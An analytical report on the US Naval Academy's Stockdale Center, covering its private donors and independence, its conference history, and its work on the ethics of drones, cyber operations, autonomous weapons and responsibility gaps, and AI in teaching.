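Federal money covers the Academy's core operations but only a small part of the Center's research. In 2023–24 the government paid for six of the Center's posts, held by three serving officers, an assistant director, an event planner and a financial analyst. Donors paid for 11, including those of the director, his deputy and everyone whose main job was research.

| Privately funded post, 2023–24 | Donor in the title | Holder |
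|---|---|---|
| Director | Roger and Linda Tetrault | Joseph Thomas |
| Deputy director | Robert and Mary Looker | Jeffrey Macris |
| Director of strategy and research | Volgenau | Edward Barrett |
| Director of influencer development | Timothy and Susanne Sullivan | Celeste Raver |
| Director of leadership innovation | none | Michael Sears |
| Distinguished Chair in Ethics | Class of 1965 | David Luban |
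| Distinguished Chair of Leadership | none | John Wissler |
| Resident fellow | Class of 1958 (Susan Rorer Whitby) | William Galston |
| Resident fellow | Class of 1962 | Dustin Sebell |
| Resident fellow | Class of 1973 | Bradley Lewis |
| Resident fellow | Donald S. Freeman, Jr. | Graeme Wood |

The donor reports don't include a dollar figure for the federal share. The U.S. Naval Academy Alumni Association and Foundation raised $22,712,270 for the Center from 3,490 private donors in its campaign. That averages about $6,500 each, but a few large gifts probably account for much of the total, since endowing even one post is expensive. Michael Bloomberg adds to Cindy McCain's endowment for the conference, and the classes of 1965 and 1986 also contributed to it in 2018. The Center's innovation laboratory, which makes simulations and podcasts, is named after Boeing.

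### Can the Center be independent?

A center with this budget has reason to keep its donors happy. In its 2023–24 report, the Stockdale Center called unrestricted gifts its "lifeblood" and wrote that it could not accomplish its mission without them. Many of the donors are graduates who love the Academy, and Boeing sells aircraft to the Navy. There is no evidence that a donor has dictated a topic or a conclusion. Pressure to please donors usually has its effect when the staff decide what to study. The topic for 2026–27 is "Celebrating America's 250th Anniversary: The Moral Foundations of the U.S. Founding." This is a strange topic for an inquiry because its wording presupposes that the founding deserves a celebration. It is also far removed from military operations, the fellowship's stated subject.

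The chain of command is probably the stronger constraint. The Center's staff work for the superintendent, and senior Academy leaders canceled Ryan Holiday's lecture.

Still, there is a good case for having an ethics center inside the service. A university institute could criticize the Navy more freely, but it could not have its visitors meet midshipmen every week or write cases for a course that all of them must take. Private funding also prevents Congress from ending the research simply by cutting a budget line. The fellows are mostly outsiders with careers elsewhere, so they risk little by displeasing an admiral.

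The Center has also invited dissent. Patrick Deneen, who wrote *Why Liberalism Failed*, gave a keynote in 2024 to people sworn to defend a liberal constitution. In 2025, the year of the canceled lecture, Luban pressed the audience in his keynote on how to reconcile their own moral responsibility with the authority of the institutions they serve.

Luban's question was at least as subversive as anything in Holiday's slides, but it was general, while Holiday meant to criticize the Academy itself for removing library books. The 2026 conference program fits the same pattern. The conference was due to open three days into a US naval blockade of Iran, with the war paused only by a two-week ceasefire. The organizers had planned a panel on Chinese, Russian and Iranian warfare ethics, but no session title mentioned the American side of that war. They may have fixed the program before the fighting began,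 and a speaker could have raised the subject anyway.

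## How robotics, cyber operations and AI entered the work

Three of the Center's 17 yearly conferences from 2010 to 2027 are about technology: new weapons in 2010, cyber operations in 2012 and military AI in 2022. The total includes the conference planned for 2027 and excludes 2020, when there was apparently none. Most of the subjects below come from the Center's video page.

| Year | Subject |
|---|---|
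| 2010 | Emerging military technologies |
| 2011 | Warfare ethics since 9/11 |
| 2012 | Military cyber operations |
| 2013 | Ethics and societal decline |
| 2014 | Comparative warfare ethics |
| 2015 | Teaching the just war tradition |
| 2016 | Civil-military relations |
| 2017 | Future conflict scenarios |
| 2018 | Conflict within states |
| 2019 | Moral virtue and moral injury |
| 2021 | Intelligence and gray zone operations |
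| 2022 | Military AI |
| 2023 | Moral character and its assessment |
| 2024 | Liberal democracy |
| 2025 | Probably the law and ethics of war |
| 2026 | The military profession and great power conflict |
| 2027 | The moral foundations of the American founding |

The 2024 McCain Conference was almost certainly about liberal democracy. The Stockdale Center's report to donors describes a conference on that topic in detail, with Francis Fukuyama as a keynote speaker and C-SPAN coverage of the second day. Two other sources give different topics. The video page repeats the 2022 title on military AI, which looks like a copying error. A Navy photo caption, Godfrey (2024), in *2024 Annual McCain Conference at the U.S. Naval Academy*, gives the topic as character development and assessment, but it probably reuses the wording from 2023. If so, it also supports the video page's title for 2023.

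The Stockdale Center's *Biographies 2025* lists the speakers for March 2025 but gives no theme. Most were scholars of the law or ethics of war, such as Michael Walzer, Helen Frowe and Adil Haque. Only one biography mentions AI, that of Karl Chang, a Pentagon lawyer who has also advised on autonomy in weapons.

A count of titles somewhat understates the Center's interest in technology. The 2017 conference on future conflict very likely dealt with new weapons. In 2024, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein sat on a panel with two of the Center's past and present fellows at a conference on whether AI and social media threaten democracy.

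### The 2010 project on new weapons

The Center first took up the subject in the academic year 2009–10, when American drones were striking targets in Pakistan. It had five fellows that year: Patrick Lin, a philosopher who works on robot ethics; Brad Allenby of Arizona State University; Max Mehlman of Case Western Reserve University; Stephen Coleman; and Richard O'Meara, a retired Army brigadier general. ASU News' *Garreau to attend McCain Conference at Naval Academy* (2010) describes the work as a year of research by a consortium of the Academy, Arizona State, Case Western, California Polytechnic State University and the Naval Postgraduate School. The project ended with the McCain Conference on April 22–23, 2010.

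According to Congressional Digest's *Ethical Ramifications of New Military Technologies* (2013), the conference covered unmanned systems (vehicles or weapons with nobody aboard), soldier enhancements, non-lethal weapons and cyber warfare. Before the event, ASU News had listed nanotechnology instead of non-lethal weapons.

The Center then prepared a brief for the heads of the Navy and the Marine Corps, which set out the advantages of unmanned systems, the concerns about them and strategic recommendations. The *Journal of Military Ethics* published it as "Executive Summary and Command Brief" (Barrett 2010), at the end of a special issue on the conference. *Congressional Digest* used the material three years later in an issue on the drone debate. The brief seems to have had little influence among scholars. The philosophy index PhilArchive lists one later work that cites it, by George Lucas,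 who held the Center's ethics chair. Citations are a poor measure of a brief written for military leaders, however, and its effect inside the Navy is unknown.

The special issue included a moral defense of armed robots by Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin (2010) argued from expected advances in technology and an assessment of how soldiers actually perform that robots able to use lethal force on their own could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. He thought the research was "worth pursuing vigorously" because robots that did better than soldiers, even imperfectly, would reduce civilian deaths and property damage. A robot that sometimes killed civilians wrongly would still meet Arkin's standard if it did so less often than the soldiers it replaced.

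Arkin was working on an "ethical governor," software meant to keep a weapon within moral limits. P. W. Singer of the Brookings Institution, who had just published a book on military robots, called the governor "vaporware" in *The Ethics Of Killer Apps*, meaning a design with no working product behind it. He also thought that even a working governor would face enemies who exploit the laws of war. An American Ranger in Somalia recalled a gunman who fired at him from between the legs of two kneeling women, with four children sitting on the gunman's back. In the Kosovo war, a tank crew engaged in ethnic cleansing carried women and children on the outside of the vehicle as it passed through a town. Singer argued that the law is often unclear about such cases, so a programmer can't reduce it to code.

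The vaporware charge was about the software of 2010 and has little bearing on today's. The Somali case is a more lasting problem, but it is just as hard for the Ranger, and Arkin's robot only has to do better than the Ranger. Singer shows that this would be hard to measure, because people who disagree about when to shoot will also disagree about which shooter made fewer mistakes.

In *Military 2.0*, Patrick Lin raised a more serious objection, which holds even if Arkin is right about behavior in battle. He asked whether robots would make it politically easier to go to war by sparing the lives of the side that sends them.

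Suppose robots halve the civilian deaths in each war, but a government that no longer fears its own casualties fights three times as many wars. Total civilian deaths would then rise by half. In the terms midshipmen learn, robots could improve justice in war (how it is fought) while damaging the justice of war (whether it should be fought at all). Lin raised this as a worry, without evidence that it would happen.

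He also pointed out that the Navy already had a robot that could fire by itself. Phalanx, a gun mounted on ships, has a fully automatic mode in which it identifies, tracks and shoots down incoming missiles.

Singer's paper also describes a potential donor's attempt to stop a lecture at the Center. The Center had invited Singer, apparently in 2009, to give the annual ethics lecture on robotics. The day before, the head of a private military firm wrote to call Singer "evil" and demand that the Center withdraw the invitation. US military reports had linked the firm's employees to the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison, and Singer had called for an investigation. The Academy had been seeking a donation from the firm's head. The Center looked into the complaint and let Singer speak. Sixteen years later, pressure from the chain of command stopped Ryan Holiday's lecture.

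### Cyber operations in 2012

In April 2010, a representative of a leading foundation told Singer that its board would know in "about 3 or 4 years" whether cybersecurity was important. The Center moved faster and made military cyber operations its topic for 2011–12. The fellows were Randall Dipert, Bradley Strawser, Chris Eberle and Pano Yannakogeorgos.

Dipert and Strawser had both written for the 2010 special issue. Dipert argued that just war theory does not apply straightforwardly to cyberwarfare. An attack on a country's networks can do serious harm without killing anyone or causing lasting physical damage, and the victim often can't tell who did it. Both points make the rules in the Academy's core course harder to apply. An officer who has to weigh civilian harm against military gain needs to know whether a week without banking counts as harm, and a state can't justly strike back at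 an attacker it has not identified.

In his article on drones, Strawser argued that a state has a duty to shield troops who are fighting justly, provided that the protection doesn't make them less able to do so. On this view, the state must use drones wherever they work about as well as crewed aircraft. The argument is strong for remotely piloted weapons, but it does not settle whether a weapon should choose its own targets.

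No conference since then has focused mainly on cyber operations, although the 2021 conference covered a related subject, gray zone operations, which are hostile acts short of open war.

### The 2022 conference on military AI

By 2022 the armed forces had officials whose job was AI ethics, and several of them spoke at a conference in Annapolis. The Stockdale Center organized it in association with a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) project on AI and virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that focuses on character. The speakers included the Navy's chief AI officer, AI ethics officers from the Army and the Air Force, and Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (PRIO, 2022). Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, and the engineer Missy Cummings also spoke.

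The conference took place in the spring, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The Center has not devoted a conference to AI since then.

### Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills?

Two people at the Center have tried to answer the best-known moral argument against autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the argument in 2007. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, sets it out in a version he takes from a later paper that Strawser co-wrote. It has four premises:

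1. To wage war permissibly, we must be able to hold someone justly responsible for the enemy soldiers we kill.
2. It would be unjust to hold the programmer or the commander responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
3. It makes no sense to hold the weapon itself responsible.
4. There is no other plausible candidate.

If all four premises are true, nobody is responsible for these deaths, which is the "responsibility gap," and using the weapon is wrong. The first premise is based on respect, because Sparrow thinks that killing people when no one can answer for it treats them "like vermin." The premise covers lawful killings of enemy soldiers as well as war crimes. The second premise is based on unpredictability, because a weapon that acts on its own in a chaotic place may do things that its makers and users did not intend and could not have foreseen.

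Patrick Smith, a fellow from 2021 to 2023, replied in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022). He accepts that it can be unfair to put the full blame on a commander. In his example, a drone clearing a room uses radar and lidar to decide in a split second that a person inside is a combatant, and kills him. The drone calculates too fast for any officer to check its judgment. But Smith rejects the premise that nobody else can be held responsible. He thinks institutions can assign responsibility fairly among many people, much as a tax system assigns shares of a cost.

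He gives three reasons for starting with institutions. Individuals can't carry the burden of supervising such machines. The machines also change what soldiers perceive and what they believe they can do, so the people who design and buy them partly shape soldiers' choices. And some of the values involved, such as public trust in weapons testing, belong to institutions rather than to any one soldier.

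Smith then distinguishes between ways of holding people accountable. After an unlawful killing, the manufacturer might pay compensation, the commander might lose a promotion, and someone else might face criminal charges. To decide who should face which consequences, he uses John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks people to choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. An executive who might turn out to be the lieutenant in the field would not agree to rules that protect only executives. As an example of why this matters, Smith cites computer simulations he has seen, which defense consultants use to test tactics. These simulations indirectly influence what the military buys, yet they include no civilians.

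This is a sensible policy, but it answers Sparrow only if holding someone accountable is enough. Under Smith's scheme, a lieutenant could lose a promotion over a failure he did everything possible to prevent. He would be held accountable for the death without deserving blame for it, and Sparrow was asking for someone who deserves blame. Smith could reply that we owe our enemies an accounting even when no one is to blame, but that claim needs a full defense, and I don't find one in the paper.

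Michael Robillard, a former fellow who now teaches ethics at the Center, denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that if an autonomous weapon is a genuine agent that makes its own decisions, then it is responsible for them, and it would also have rights, or at least interests that deserve moral concern. That contradicts the premise that we can't hold the weapon responsible. If it is not a genuine agent, he argues, the people who designed, deployed and used it are responsible, as in any other complicated group action. That contradicts the premise that we can't hold programmers and commanders responsible.

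Robillard is sure that no AI will ever be conscious, and he thinks "emergence" explains consciousness no better than magic does. Many philosophers would disagree, but his argument doesn't depend on who is right.

The weak step in Robillard's argument is the move from "the weapon is not an agent" to "the people are responsible." Sparrow already agrees that the people are the obvious candidates, but he argues that they may have had no way to foresee what happened. Robillard doesn't show that they could have foreseen it. He also allows that there are genuine accidents for which no one is responsible, though he adds that these are not unique to autonomous weapons.

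That concession weakens his claim that there is never a gap, but it also suggests a better reply. Ordinary shells and missiles malfunction too, and sometimes nobody is to blame. If one blameless death made a weapon impermissible, hardly any would be permissible, so Sparrow's first premise looks too strict. Commanders can also be responsible for a risk without foreseeing each result. An officer who deploys a weapon knowing that it misidentifies one target in a thousand can't predict which killing will be the mistake, but has chosen to accept such mistakes. The Academy's core course already teaches that planners should reason this way about civilian deaths in an air strike. Sparrow's argument still works as a warning, but only about weapons whose error rates nobody knows.

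Robillard also worries that phrases such as "fully autonomous" and "out of the loop" encourage designers to believe they are not responsible. He offers no evidence about what designers believe, but Singer's paper has a little. In a 2009 survey of 25 leading figures in robotics, 60 percent foresaw no social, ethical or moral problems from unmanned systems.

### AI in the classroom

The Center also works on AI as a teaching tool, separately from its research on weapons and with more enthusiasm. Much of this work comes from the Boeing Leadership Innovation Laboratory, which added a focus on AI, leadership and ethics in 2024. Midshipmen work through the laboratory's simulations on their phones. One, set in the South China Sea, introduces them to what AI can and can't do in the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that officers use to describe decisions in battle. The laboratory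 also built a website on AI in education and ran a podcast series on AI for faculty and midshipmen.

In June 2024 the Center held two workshops on generative AI for 36 teachers, 32 from the Academy and four from other service academies, and paid them for 30 hours of summer work. According to the Center, the participants were to learn how a large language model works, consider how it affects moral reasoning and moral perception, and develop a project for their own courses. The concern about moral perception is sound, because a midshipman who asks a chatbot to find the ethical problem in a case gets less practice at noticing such problems. The Center cites the workshops' popularity as evidence of their success but does not report any effect on students.

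In his letter to donors that year, the director, Joseph Thomas, asked what advantages AI offers in combat, when a human must stay in the loop, and how AI might manipulate people's beliefs. By early 2026 the emphasis had shifted toward adoption. "Embracing the Future," a post featured on the Stockdale Center's *Ethics Center Home*, describes the Academy as a "micro-laboratory" for AI and names path dependence (sticking with old methods because they are established) and risk aversion as obstacles. This is reasonable advice for a classroom, where a failed experiment may do little harm, but not for weapons. Robillard wants weapons designers to show the same diligence as doctors and lawyers.

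### The 2026 panel and the 2027 theme

One of the nine sessions at the Stockdale Center's April 2026 conference was a panel on AI, called "AI & supersoldiers." The speakers were Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, and Peter Emanuel, an Army bioengineering scientist. Davidovic had been a fellow in 2021–22 and had spoken at the 2022 conference. The pairing of machines with enhanced soldiers goes back to the 2010 project, when Lin described robotics and human enhancement as two routes to the same super-warfighter. He also asked whether a treatment that removed a soldier's fear or anger would have to be reversible, since most soldiers eventually return to civilian life.

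The Center has chosen the moral foundations of the American founding as its theme for 2027, and none of the four fellows' biographies mentions military technology. The closest connection is that one of them, Nathan Pippenger, a political theorist at the Academy, is also a fellow with a Georgetown University initiative on AI and democratic citizenship.
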